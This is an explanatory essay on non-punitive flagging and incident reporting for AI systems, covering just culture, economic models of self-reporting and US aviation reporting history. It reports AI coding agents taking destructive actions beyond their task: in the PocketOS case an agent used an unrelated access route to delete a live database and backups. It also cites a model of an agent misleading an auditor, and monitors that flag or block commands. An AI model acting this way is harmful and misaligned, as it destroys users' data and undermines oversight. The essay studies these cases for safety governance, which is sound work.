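# Non-punitive flagging of unsafe AI outputs and incident reporting

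## Flags, reports and penalties

Non-punitive flagging means marking a risky output or action of an AI system for later review, without stopping it or penalising anyone. Incident reporting means telling another team, a company or an authority about an event that caused harm (an incident) or could have caused it (a near miss). Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have run reporting schemes for decades, and many include some promise not to punish people who report. The reasoning is that people who expect to be punished for admitting a mistake will keep quiet, and then nobody else can learn from it.

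### One deletion, three responses

Suppose a small web-hosting firm uses a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs commands by itself, to free up disk space. The firm is the deployer, and the company that trained the model is the developer. A second program, the monitor, checks every command the agent issues. While clearing out temporary files, the agent also deletes a customer's folder of invoices.

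If the monitor can only flag, it marks the command as risky, but the command still runs and deletes the customer's invoices. An engineer later opens the transcript, the full record of the agent's instructions, reasoning and actions, and sees that the agent mistook a live folder for a spare copy. A monitor that can block stops the command, so the customer keeps the invoices and the event becomes a near miss. It will also stop some harmless deletions, which someone then has to review.

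Penalties fall on people and companies after the incident. The hosting firm might dismiss the engineer who set the agent's permissions, the developer might close the firm's account, or a regulator might fine either company, but none of this would restore the invoices. Penalties can make people more careful when setting up another agent, but also less willing to record what the previous one did.

Companies can combine these responses, for example by blocking a command and also flagging it. They can also flag an action and later dismiss someone because of the flag, which makes the flag punitive in practice. Flagging is common at AI companies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes a layered system in which fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower and more thorough classifiers examine the flagged interactions later, and periodic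 reviews of pooled logs look for failures that the fast classifiers miss.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder's account in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent hit a credential problem during a routine task in a test environment. It then used an access route unrelated to the task to delete the storage volume that held the database and its latest backups at the firm's cloud provider, Railway. No confirmation step blocked the deletion, and the newest copy that PocketOS could recover was three months old.

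### From event to lesson

Learning from an event takes four steps. Someone or something detects the event, someone inside the organisation flags it, a person with authority decides whether to report it, and whoever receives the report may then use it. At the hosting firm, the monitor detects the deletion, the flag prompts an engineer to read the transcript, a manager decides whether to tell the developer, and the developer, if told, changes the agent to ask before deleting a live folder.

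Some events are lost at every step. A promise not to punish helps mainly where a person has to decide whether to speak up, and does little for detection. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which 38.3% of incidents were discovered through human reports because the automated monitors had missed them.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals' own systems had missed half of the harm events identified by the inspector general of the US health department. Hospitals investigated few of the events they did capture, and even fewer led to improvements, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*. Fear of punishment explains only part of the missed reporting. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm, as OPEN MINDS notes in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare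 Beneficiaries*. Immunity, an authority's promise not to punish a reported event, could not have prompted staff to report harm they had not recognised.

Even a frank report of an AI incident that reaches the right people can teach very little, because the field still lacks agreed ways to classify and investigate incidents. Wei and Heim (2025) identified this gap in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries.

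### Who reports, and what they fear

Several people may know about the lost invoices, and each has someone different to tell and something different to lose.

| Who knows | Whom they might tell | What they may fear |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | A manager, an internal safety team, a regulator | Dismissal |
| Deployer | The developer, its customers, a regulator | A lawsuit, a fine, lost customers, a closed account |
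| Developer | A regulator, other developers, the public | A fine, a lawsuit, lost reputation |
| User | The deployer, a public database, the press | An account ban, ridicule |
| Outside researcher | The developer, a public database | An account ban, a lawsuit |

AI companies differ widely in what they promise their employees. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated the published safety policies of twelve companies, and eight scored 10% or less for risk culture. Anthropic scored 90%. Its policy lets staff report breaches anonymously and commits the company to protecting them from retaliation. Microsoft scored 75% and also offers both protections. OpenAI scored 25%, with a whistleblower policy but no commitment against retaliation. The scores are based on written promises, so a high score does not show that staff trust the reporting channel.

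Companies worry more about courts. Wei and Heim found that legal uncertainty and fear of liability are among the most common reasons individuals and companies give for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law kept their reports out of litigation. Firms that expect a lawsuit may also deliberately keep fewer records, leaving no transcript for anyone to flag.

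In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If AI users behave the same way, deployers will hear about far more problems than regulators will.

Disclosing an incident publicly can bring ridicule. One developer described on Reddit how a Claude Code agent had deleted about 48,000 live files during a clean-up. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* counted more than 1,400 responses, many of them mocking the lack of backups, although no authority had penalised anybody. The post is no longer online.

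Outside researchers risk having their accounts closed by the developer, because testing a model for dangerous behaviour can look exactly like misuse. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who act in good faith within set limits.

### What "non-punitive" leaves in place

It matters which penalty a scheme removes and who can still impose the others. If a regulator promises the hosting firm immunity for any deletion it reports, the firm avoids a fine, but the customer can still sue and may ask the court for the report. The developer can also close the firm's account, the press can name the firm, and the manager can dismiss the engineer. Even the much-copied US aviation waiver reproduced in James Reason's *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997) still allows a formal finding that pilots broke the rules, though it spares them a fine or a suspended licence.

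After the PocketOS deletion, the founder wrote that the firm had "contacted legal counsel" and was documenting everything, Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Every company involved then had reason to expect a lawyer to read whatever it wrote about the event. Outside groups compiled the public record. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue built from volunteers' submissions, gathered press articles about the deletion. In *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, classed the deletion as an incident because it harmed property and the people relying on the service.

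Waiving every penalty would leave the customer without redress. Wei and Heim also point out that learning from events and holding someone responsible for them require opposite designs, so few schemes do both. The usual result is a patchwork of promises that offer only partial protection. Reason quotes David Marx, an aircraft engineer who later trained as a lawyer, complaining that airline employees would need to be lawyers to work out whether speaking up was safe.

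### Just culture

Most schemes protect honest mistakes but not worse conduct, a policy safety specialists call a just culture. James Reason argued that punishing every unsafe act would be unfair, because circumstances produce most of them, and that a blanket amnesty would lack credibility with workers, who tend to know which colleagues are reckless.

Reason's method is a series of questions about each unsafe act. Did the person intend both the action and its result? If so, the act may be sabotage. Were they under the influence of drugs or alcohol? Did they knowingly break a safe procedure, and was that procedure workable? Would a colleague with the same training probably have done the same thing in the same situation? This is the substitution test, and a yes suggests that blame is inappropriate. If the answer is no, poor training may still be the cause. Reason guessed from experience, without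 a count, that 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless.

Marx took the idea into health care and sorted conduct by the choice behind it. PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007) names three types: human error, at-risk behaviour (a shortcut that people have persuaded themselves is fine) and recklessness. The 2001 list also included negligent conduct and knowing violations, and the 2019 list added causing harm knowingly or on purpose, as Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021) records. Managers should console people who make honest errors and fix the system, coach those who take risky shortcuts, and discipline those who are reckless. Deliberate harm may be a matter for the police.

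Any of four engineers could have caused the loss of the invoices. One mistyped a folder name. One gave the agent full permissions, as everybody on the team did, because approval prompts slowed the work down. One knew that the agent had wiped a live folder the week before but switched off the approval step anyway to get home early. One wanted to hurt the customer. Because the log shows the same deletion in all four cases, whether the engineer keeps the scheme's protection depends on what the engineer knew and wanted.

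ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior* defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so someone who knowingly breaks a rule isn't necessarily reckless. They may believe the shortcut is safe, especially if the whole team takes it, and ECRI recommends coaching in that case. In ECRI's experience, employers often make the mistake of disciplining every knowing violation.

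Marx also insists on judging the choice and ignoring the outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the case for protecting near misses. Wei and Heim report a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, since no harm occurred. If a block had saved the invoices from the engineer who wanted to get home early, that reasoning would excuse the engineer, but Marx would still discipline them. A scheme that promises to protect all near misses therefore protects some reckless ones too, though the information it gains may justify this.

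The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects in *A Just Culture in Your Organization* that classifying other people's conduct by their supposed intentions is "only apparently simple". Marx partly concedes this, noting that hospitals tolerate doctors who skip handwashing on their rounds, which would look reckless to an outsider, and that the local culture ultimately decides what counts as reckless. An engineer deciding whether to report has to predict how someone else will judge their state of mind, possibly after a customer has complained angrily. The substitution test helps because peers can answer it without judging anyone's state of mind, but they may share the bad habit.

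When AI is involved, the intent of the user who typed the request and of the model that carried it out can also matter. When the PocketOS founder asked the agent to explain the deletion, it produced a list of the rules it had broken and an admission that it "guessed instead of verifying". This explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because the model generated it on request after the event, though the same words from an employee would sound like an admission of recklessness.

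### What a rise in reports can mean

Three questions remain. Does flagging without blocks or penalties lead developers and deployers to report more safety events? Does protection from other kinds of penalties have the same effect? When is a flagged act by a user or model good evidence of intent?

Writers on AI safety often assume that non-punitive reporting works. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) recommends anonymous, no-fault reporting on the aviation model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) is more cautious and warns against treating a safety culture as a tool that a company can simply install. Reason thought that organisations could engineer one through practical measures. Attempts to copy aviation's reporting scheme have a mixed record at best. Wei and Heim note that the US railway regulator closely imitated it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined.

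The obvious evidence would be a count of reports before and after a change of policy. Such counts are hard to read, because the number of reports is a product of three others:

reports = events × share detected × share of detected events reported

Suppose the hosting firm's agents make 200 unsafe deletions a year, the firm detects a quarter of them, and staff report 40% of those detected. That gives 20 reports. If there are 40 reports the next year, the agents may have made 400 unsafe deletions. Alternatively, a better monitor may have caught half of the deletions, or staff may have become more candid and reported 80% of those detected. Unsafe deletions could even have fallen to 100 while detection and reporting rates both doubled, in which case a much safer firm would have filed twice as many reports. A wider definition of "incident" would also raise the number, and definitions differ on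 whether a near miss counts.

British Airways shows why a rise in safety reports is hard to interpret. Reason writes that, under a policy that reserved discipline for rare cases, the rate at which crews filed reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995. The increase could mean that the airline had become more dangerous or that its crews had become more candid. Candour is the likelier explanation because reports in the two highest risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995, although the airline graded the risks itself.

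A better check is to count events in a way that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, as the US inspector general did for hospitals. More reporting does not necessarily reduce accidents. Reason describes a Swedish workplace study in which a new reporting scheme drew more suggestions for improvement from workers, but the accident rate did not fall significantly. In a follow-up, the researchers trained people to recognise and interpret critical incidents. Injuries became 56% less severe, but accidents were as frequent as before.

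## What economic theory predicts about self-reporting

Economists who study law enforcement usually assume that a firm will report its own violation if it expects to be better off reporting than keeping quiet. They use this assumption to work out which penalties should lead firms to report and which should make them stop looking for their own mistakes. Most of the models concern polluters and corporate crime, but a developer deciding whether to disclose an incident faces much the same calculation.

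### A discount for reporting

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) gives the standard result. It starts with a regulator that can examine only a share p of firms and fines any violator it finds an amount s. A firm that breaks the rule therefore expects to pay p × s, and will break it only if doing so is worth at least that much.

Kaplow and Shavell then let firms report themselves and pay a smaller fine, r, for certain. A firm in violation will report if r is no more than p × s. If the regulator sets r at that level, breaking the rule costs as much as it did before, so the same firms break it. But the regulator no longer has to examine the firms that report themselves.

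Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator examines 20% of firms and fines violators $1 million, so a violation costs $200,000 on average. If the regulator charges $199,000 to any firm that reports itself, violators have a reason to come forward, and breaking the rule is barely cheaper than before. If 300 of 1,000 firms have broken the rule, self-reporting cuts the number of examinations from 200 to 140, because the 300 violators report and the regulator examines 20% of the other 700. At $10,000 an examination, that saves $600,000. The regulator still has to carry out the remaining 140, because no firm would volunteer to pay $199,000 if it had no risk of being caught.

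Full immunity would remove the deterrent in this model. If reporting firms paid nothing, a firm could break the rule, report the violation and keep the profit, so the expected cost of a violation would fall from $200,000 to zero. Kaplow and Shavell's result therefore supports reducing the penalty for firms that report, but not waiving it. US state laws on environmental audits seem to fit this. Guerrero and Innes found that limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it.

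Kaplow and Shavell show that much the same reasoning applies to accidents, where a firm's conduct causes harm only some of the time and the firm reports the harm when it happens. A firm that expects to pay something for each accident has a reason to take precautions, and immunity weakens that reason.

The size of the discount should depend on what the regulator already knows. If it knows that someone caused harm and is looking for the culprit, Kaplow and Shavell would give a large reduction to a firm that confesses while there is little evidence, and a small one once there is a lot.

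Reports also cost money to process. In the example, each report saves the regulator an average of $2,000 in examinations, but the regulator must also handle the 80% of violators it would otherwise have missed. If handling a case costs more than $2,500, the scheme loses money. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that it may not be worth asking for reports of the least harmful acts.

### Why a firm may decide not to look

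A firm can report only the violations it knows about, and looking for them can leave it worse off. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) makes this argument, and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) restates it as two opposing effects. Monitoring deters some employees, which reduces the number of violations the firm can be punished for. But it also creates records that the government can demand and staff can leak, so the government punishes the firm for a larger share of the violations that still happen.

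In Arlen and Kraakman's example, a firm that doesn't monitor has five violations, and the government has a one-in-five chance of detecting each, so the firm expects to pay one fine. If the firm monitors, it has three violations, but the government detects half of them, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines. The firm therefore pays more for monitoring, even though it commits fewer violations. Increasing the size of the fine makes this worse, because the extra half-fine grows too.

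A developer deciding whether to keep and scan its transcripts could face the same problem. Suppose its agents cause ten harmful incidents a year. Without transcripts, a regulator traces 10% of the incidents to the developer. Scanning costs $200,000 a year and raises that share to 30%, because the regulator can demand the transcripts. The table shows the developer's expected yearly cost, including scanning, for two sizes of fine. All the figures are invented.

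| Developer's choice | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Keep no transcripts: ten incidents | $1.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Scan transcripts: six incidents remain | $2.0 million | $3.8 million |
| Scan transcripts: two incidents remain | $0.8 million | $1.4 million |

If scanning prevents four of the ten incidents, the developer saves $1 million by keeping no transcripts, and doubling the fine raises that saving to $1.8 million. If scanning prevents eight, it pays for itself, and a larger fine makes it more worthwhile. At these detection rates, scanning has to prevent more than two-thirds of incidents before a fine of any size encourages it. Larger penalties therefore reduce monitoring only when monitoring increases a firm's expected fines. This is most likely for a developer that scans its transcripts but rarely fixes what it finds.

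Firms that report their own violations can be punished for them. In a case described in *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000), the Coors brewery in Colorado discovered during a costly review of its own operations that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. Coors disclosed the results, and the state then sought more than $1 million in fines for violations that it would never have found by itself. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes a similar problem in cyber insurance, where firms bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and predicts that firms will do the same with AI.

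Arlen and Kraakman also argue that once an incident has happened, investigating it can't prevent it and may well increase the firm's liability. A developer might sincerely promise to follow up every flag and then find, each time one arrives, that it would be cheaper not to. Employees who realise this have little reason to take the promise seriously.

### Rewarding firms that look

One remedy is to stop the government from using a firm's own findings against it, but Arlen and Kraakman are sceptical. Under "use immunity", the government could use the findings to prosecute the employees responsible but not the firm. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that any firm would trust officials to ignore what they had read. An audit privilege goes further and keeps the documents out of legal proceedings, which also shields the guilty employees. At least 18 US states had some kind of environmental audit privilege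 by the end of 1996. A privilege removes one reason for firms not to investigate themselves, but gives them no positive reason to do so.

Arlen and Kraakman prefer two levels of fine. A firm pays the lower one if it monitored properly, investigated its suspicions and reported whatever it found, and the higher one otherwise. In their example, half of all violations come to light at a firm that monitors and reports. If each violation does $100,000 of harm (an invented figure), the lower fine should be $200,000, so that the firm pays for the harm on average.

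The higher fine must make both reporting and monitoring worthwhile. Arlen and Kraakman assume that the government would eventually discover 80% of the violations a firm already knows about. Reporting then pays if the higher fine is at least $250,000, since 80% of that is $200,000. For monitoring to pay, the fine must be at least the cost of monitoring plus three times the harm, or $350,000 if monitoring costs $50,000. The regulator should choose the larger figure. It also has to judge whether the firm monitored well enough, though Arlen and Kraakman think it only needs to ask whether one more precaution would have been worth its cost.

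This scheme can backfire if a firm doubts that its employees will pass on what they find. The firm may give up monitoring too, because it expects to lose the discount anyway. Arlen and Kraakman would therefore give a partial discount for monitoring alone or reporting alone.

Pfaff and Sanchirico focus on firms that don't know whether they are breaking the rules. They propose larger fines for firms that haven't investigated themselves, so that a firm's average payment equals the harm whether or not it investigated. If the regulator catches 30% of violations at firms that investigate themselves and 15% at firms that don't, the fines would be about 3.3 and 6.7 times the harm. Regulators can rarely see whether a firm investigated, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest ways to infer it.

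The regulator could base the fine on how it caught the firm. In the paper's example, internal documents help to expose 70% of the violators caught after investigating themselves, but only 20% of those caught without having investigated. If the regulator charges one and a third times the harm when documents helped and eight times the harm when they didn't, firms that investigated and firms that didn't will both pay for the harm on average. (The paper gives the lower multiple as one-third, but the average fine only equals the harm at one and a third.) For AI, this would mean a much lighter fine when the evidence came from the developer's own transcripts.

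Disclosure is another sign that a firm has looked for violations, since it can't reveal what it never found. But Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that firms may confess to something minor to draw attention away from something serious. Kaplow and Shavell's answer, in a model with several kinds of violation, is for the regulator to keep examining firms that admit to lesser violations, though less often than firms that report nothing. It doesn't examine firms that admit to the worst violations.

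Pfaff and Sanchirico's last suggestion, "inverse negligence", is an extra fine for any harm that the firm would have fixed if it had looked. If a cheap approval step would have saved the customer's invoices, the hosting firm would pay extra for not noticing that the step was missing. Criminal law often does the opposite by punishing a firm more severely if it knew about a problem and left it alone, which gives firms a reason to stay ignorant. The drawback of inverse negligence is that the regulator has to know roughly what each fix would have cost.

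### When reporting pays

These models, with lawsuits and reputation added, give a single condition. A developer that knows about an incident and cares only about its own costs will report it if

R + L < g × (S + M)

R is the regulator's penalty after a report, and L is what the developer then loses through lawsuits and damage to its reputation. On the other side, g is the chance that an unreported incident comes out, S is the regulator's penalty for keeping it quiet, and M is what the developer loses through lawsuits and damage to its reputation in that case. Without L and M, this is Arlen and Kraakman's condition for reporting.

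Suppose a developer learns that its agent has deleted customers' files. The incident has a 20% chance of becoming public. If it does, lawsuits and lost customers will cost the developer $300,000, no matter who reveals it. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| Regulator's policy | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 fine after a report, $1 million after silence | $450,000 | $260,000 | Silence |
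| Immunity after a report, $1 million after silence | $300,000 | $260,000 | Silence |
| Immunity and confidentiality, which cuts lawsuits and lost custom to $100,000; $1 million after silence | $100,000 | $260,000 | Reporting |
| $150,000 fine after a report, $2 million after silence | $450,000 | $460,000 | Reporting |

Immunity from the regulator does not make reporting worthwhile here, because lawsuits and lost customers alone cost the developer more than it expects to lose by keeping quiet. Doubling the penalty for silence does make reporting worthwhile, even though the developer still pays a fine when it reports, and so does keeping the report confidential and out of court.

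Immunity can make reporting cheaper than silence when the other losses are small. If lawsuits and lost customers cost only $100,000, reporting costs $250,000 with the fine and $100,000 without it, while silence costs $220,000. Near misses may often involve such small losses, since they leave no victim to sue. Immunity is also wasted on a developer that would have reported anyway.

In an entirely non-punitive scheme, the regulator's penalties disappear from both sides of the condition. If lawsuits and reputational damage also harm the developer equally however an incident comes out, the condition becomes L < g × L, which can't be true unless L is negative. Immunity is therefore valuable only if developers risk punishment for staying silent. Without that risk, a voluntary scheme has to keep reports confidential, give something back to those who report, or rely on people wanting to help.

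Penalties for silence also have limits. If the chance of discovery in the example were 1% instead of 20%, the penalty would have to exceed $44.7 million, which is more than a small developer could pay. Arlen and Kraakman cite a finding that 35.7% of organisations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 couldn't afford to compensate for the harm they had done. Raising the chance of discovery may be more practical. At 40%, the original fines would be enough to make the developer report.

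Whistleblowers and journalists can both raise that chance, but journalists may also displace official checks. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models commentators who investigate AI developers. If commentators lose little from inaccurate reports and gain little from accurate ones, factual reporting collapses and unsafe development increases. If they investigate well, regulators put too little effort into their own checks.

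A penalty for failing to report can also recreate Arlen's problem. The penalty applies only to developers that know about an incident, so a developer can avoid it by keeping no transcripts. A regulator that uses this penalty therefore also needs to reward developers for looking for incidents, or to penalize them more heavily for incidents they would have found if they had looked.

Enforcing a duty to report doesn't require punishing the person who speaks up. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, points to European aviation law, which combines such a duty with a just culture and de-identification (the removal of identifying details). A regulator could similarly fine an AI developer for hiding an incident while protecting the engineer who reported it.

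### Models written with AI in mind

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar condition for an AI agent that has to justify its proposed actions to an auditor. Suppose the agent gains 100 points if a forbidden action gets through and loses 400 if the auditor catches it, and that honest and misleading justifications take the same effort to produce. With these invented figures, the agent has no incentive to mislead once the auditor catches at least 20% of misleading justifications. The model concerns an agent's honesty about a proposed action, whereas a company disclosing an incident also has to consider lawsuits and customers.

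How much a company loses by reporting can depend on whether its rivals report too. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, includes one about two payment companies that discover someone has tampered with their shared ledger. If both report, both face fines and angry customers but look responsible. If only one reports, it takes the blame and loses major clients to the other. If both keep quiet, they risk catastrophic sanctions later. The scenario is not evidence about real firms, but it shows why requiring every firm to report might reduce what each one loses by being honest.

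*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates competing AI providers that lose consumers' goodwill when incidents occur. It leaves out whistleblowers and regulators who uncover hidden failures during audits. Since they largely determine the chance that a concealed incident is discovered, the simulation can't show whether providers would benefit from concealing incidents.

### Where AI may not fit

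Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that Kaplow and Shavell's basic model assumes violators know what they have done. Kaplow and Shavell themselves mention a firm that doesn't realise a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. An AI developer may likewise miss an incident, or notice it without knowing that it counts as one, like the hospital staff who didn't recognise harm.

The regulator and the developer also need similar estimates of the chance that an incident will be discovered. Suppose the regulator estimates 20% and offers a fine of $199,000 for reporting, instead of $1 million if the incident is discovered without a report. A developer that estimates 5% expects to lose only $50,000 by keeping quiet, so it won't report. Developers will often have the more accurate estimate. A customer soon notices missing invoices, but perhaps only a developer's own staff know that a model got round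 a restriction during an internal test. A discount based on the average chance of discovery would then mostly attract reports of incidents that were likely to come out anyway.

Arlen and Kraakman treat the firm as a single, profit-maximising decision-maker. In practice, the engineer who reads a flag may risk dismissal by passing it on and risk nothing by closing it. Giving the company immunity doesn't change that, and neither does fining it, unless the fine leads managers to treat the engineer differently.

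Kaplow and Shavell also leave out what other firms can learn from a report, although that is the main purpose of most safety reporting. They count lower enforcement costs and less risk for those who report, and mention only in a footnote that early warning of a toxic spill can limit the damage. If one report allows ten other developers to fix the same flaw, a regulator might reasonably charge much less than p × s, or even nothing, to encourage such reports, even though this would weaken deterrence. The more the developers' care depends on fear of the fine, the worse this tradeoff becomes.

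## What happened when aviation granted and withdrew immunity

Since 1956, US aviation authorities have promised three times to protect people who report near misses. They withdrew the first two promises and narrowed the third. If immunity makes people report, reports should have risen with each promise and fallen with each withdrawal. But the surviving counts are less complete than aviation's reputation suggests, and other things almost always changed at the same time as the penalty.

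### The promises of 1956 and 1968

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the US flying rules, made the first promise of limited immunity in February 1956. Near midair collisions were becoming more frequent. The Board thought it futile to order pilots to report them, because in many cases one of the pilots had broken a rule and would keep quiet. In *Voluntary Pilot Report of Near Mid-Air ("Near-Miss") Collision* (1956), the Board promised to keep a reporting pilot's name secret and not to use the report to punish anyone. It could still punish the pilot on evidence from elsewhere.

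This gave pilots little reason to report. Filing a report couldn't harm them, but it didn't reduce the risk from other witnesses. The new Federal Aviation Agency (FAA, now the Federal Aviation Administration) withdrew the promise in July 1959. The FAA's *Voluntary Pilot Report of Near Mid-Air ("Near-Miss") Collision* (1959) gives two reasons: the Board thought that further reports would only repeat what it already knew, and FAA staff had begun to investigate near misses themselves, which could lead to enforcement. It does not list abuse by pilots as a reason.

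The second promise, from 1 January 1968, was far broader. The FAA believed that fear of enforcement was stopping people from reporting many near misses. Under the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), one report protected everyone involved, even if a later investigation found that they had broken the rules. The policy made no exception for recklessness or deliberate acts. On request, the FAA would also withhold names from the public.

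The FAA had planned a one-year study. In December 1968, it called reporting under the policy successful and extended the policy for a year, in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968). It then extended the policy to the end of 1971, in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), to measure whether the changes it had made after the study were working. In January 1972 it announced, in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972), that it had stopped granting immunity. It gave no reason, but said it would still respond to reports with corrective action rather than discipline.

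*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law-journal history, says that reports then fell dramatically and that the FAA abandoned the scheme because so few were coming in. This would be strong evidence that people stop reporting when they lose immunity if it were better documented, but it rests on testimony to Congress in 1979 from industry and union leaders who were defending immunity. Neither the FAA's circulars nor Eisenbraun gives a yearly count of reports before or after the change. Eisenbraun also writes that the immunity lasted about a year, but the circulars show that it lasted four.

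Even good counts would have been hard to interpret. When the FAA introduced the immunity, it also issued a postage-free form and told controllers to stop asking pilots whether they intended to file an official report. Either change could have affected how many pilots reported.

### The warning that did not reach TWA

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, through cloud. The crew descended to 1,800 feet before it was safe to do so, and the aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, blamed confusion over air traffic control terms and a chart that showed the altitude limits poorly, as NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) recounts.

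Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place. They survived because they were in good weather and could see the mountain, according to *Early Warning*, a paper on confidential reporting. They told United through a new company scheme that let crews report hazards anonymously, and United warned its other pilots. According to NASA, somebody also notified the FAA. But there was no accepted way to pass such details to pilots at other airlines, and TWA's crew flew the approach without the warning.

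Immunity from the regulator would not have saved flight 514. The United crew noticed the hazard and reported it, their airline acted on the report, and the regulator heard about it too. United's promise of anonymity may well have helped the crew to speak up. The process failed at the last step, which was to warn everyone else who faced the same danger.

### Why the FAA's own programme failed

A task force of senior pilots had already recommended a national reporting scheme, and the crash made the case much stronger. The FAA launched the Aviation Safety Reporting Program in spring 1975, which waived disciplinary action against people who reported promptly and against anyone else involved. The waiver did not cover crimes, accidents, reckless operation, wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

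Few people used the programme. Eisenbraun writes that most aviation organisations opposed it, partly because they believed the FAA had refused to share the data from its earlier near-miss study and had manipulated or omitted some of it. The FAA could also suspend pilots' licences, so anyone who reported a mistake had to trust the agency to keep reporting separate from enforcement.

The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA had no power to punish pilots, and its researchers were already studying human error in flying. The FAA also asked organisations representing pilots, controllers and business aviation to support the scheme. They agreed to recommend it to their members once the FAA had promised to keep airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database.

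The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, counted 1,464 reports in its first three months, about three times what its designers had expected. Witnesses told Congress that reports rose roughly tenfold when NASA took over from the FAA. ASRS was soon receiving more than 5,000 reports a year, so the FAA's programme would have been receiving around 500.

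The FAA offered much the same waiver in both programmes. The main differences were who received the reports and whether the pilots' and controllers' organisations supported the scheme. This comparison is the best evidence from aviation that immunity isn't enough if people distrust the authority offering it. It doesn't show that trust is enough without immunity, because ASRS had both. But William Reynard, a lawyer who directed ASRS from 1980 to 1996, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the FAA offered the waiver even though aviation groups had not specifically asked for it.

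### How ASRS handles a report

Suppose a pilot, distracted by a radio call, climbs 400 feet above the assigned altitude, and the controller notices. The pilot describes the mistake on an ASRS form and sends it to NASA. The form has a detachable identity strip with the pilot's contact details.

A lawyer with a background in aviation reads the form first. NASA would send it to the Justice Department if it described a crime, or to the National Transportation Safety Board if it described an accident, with the pilot's name still on it. Such reports lose both confidentiality and immunity, and NASA tells the person who filed them. NASA doesn't screen reports for breaches of the flying rules, so the pilot's mistake doesn't trigger a referral.

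An analyst with expertise in flying or air traffic control then reads the report and may call the pilot with questions. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached the person in about 70% of those cases. The analyst removes the identity strip and sends it back to the pilot with a date stamp. De-identification also includes deleting the names of people and companies and any aircraft names or numbers. NASA's goal in 1979 was to finish this within 72 hours.

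Analysts may not check a pilot's account with anyone else, so the database contains unverified accounts. They are still useful when several describe the same danger. Eisenbraun describes a case in which a controller directed a pilot towards Las Vegas at 3,500 feet on a moonless night. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report, and NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures. This step had failed before the TWA crash.

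Reynard distinguishes two protections for the pilot who climbed too high. "Use immunity" means that the FAA can't use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish the pilot. "Transactional immunity" applies when the FAA learns about the mistake from somebody else, in this case the controller. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* makes clear that the agency will still act on violations that it discovers in other ways, but it waives the penalty if the pilot meets four conditions:

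- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent a report to NASA within ten days.

The FAA may still record the violation. The returned strip proves that the pilot filed a report. If the same pilot makes another mistake three years later, they can report it, but the earlier violation disqualifies them from the waiver. Dyer's *Aviation Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy* describes the same ten-day and five-year limits in the current scheme.

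ASRS therefore rewards reporting in a way that the 1956 rule did not. Filing a report takes a few minutes and protects the pilot against a penalty if somebody else tells the FAA, while a pilot who stays silent remains exposed. This protection is worth most to pilots who think someone may have seen them.

The condition about deliberate acts requires the FAA to judge the pilot's intent from evidence other than the report, which it can't use for enforcement. NASA has the pilot's frank account but doesn't judge intent.

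### The dispute of 1979

The original waiver was much more generous. A report from anybody, normally within five days, protected everyone involved, and the FAA dropped its investigation once it learned that NASA had received a report. In March 1979, FAA administrator Langhorne Bond announced that he would abolish the waiver and keep only the confidentiality, which would have returned pilots to roughly the terms of 1956.

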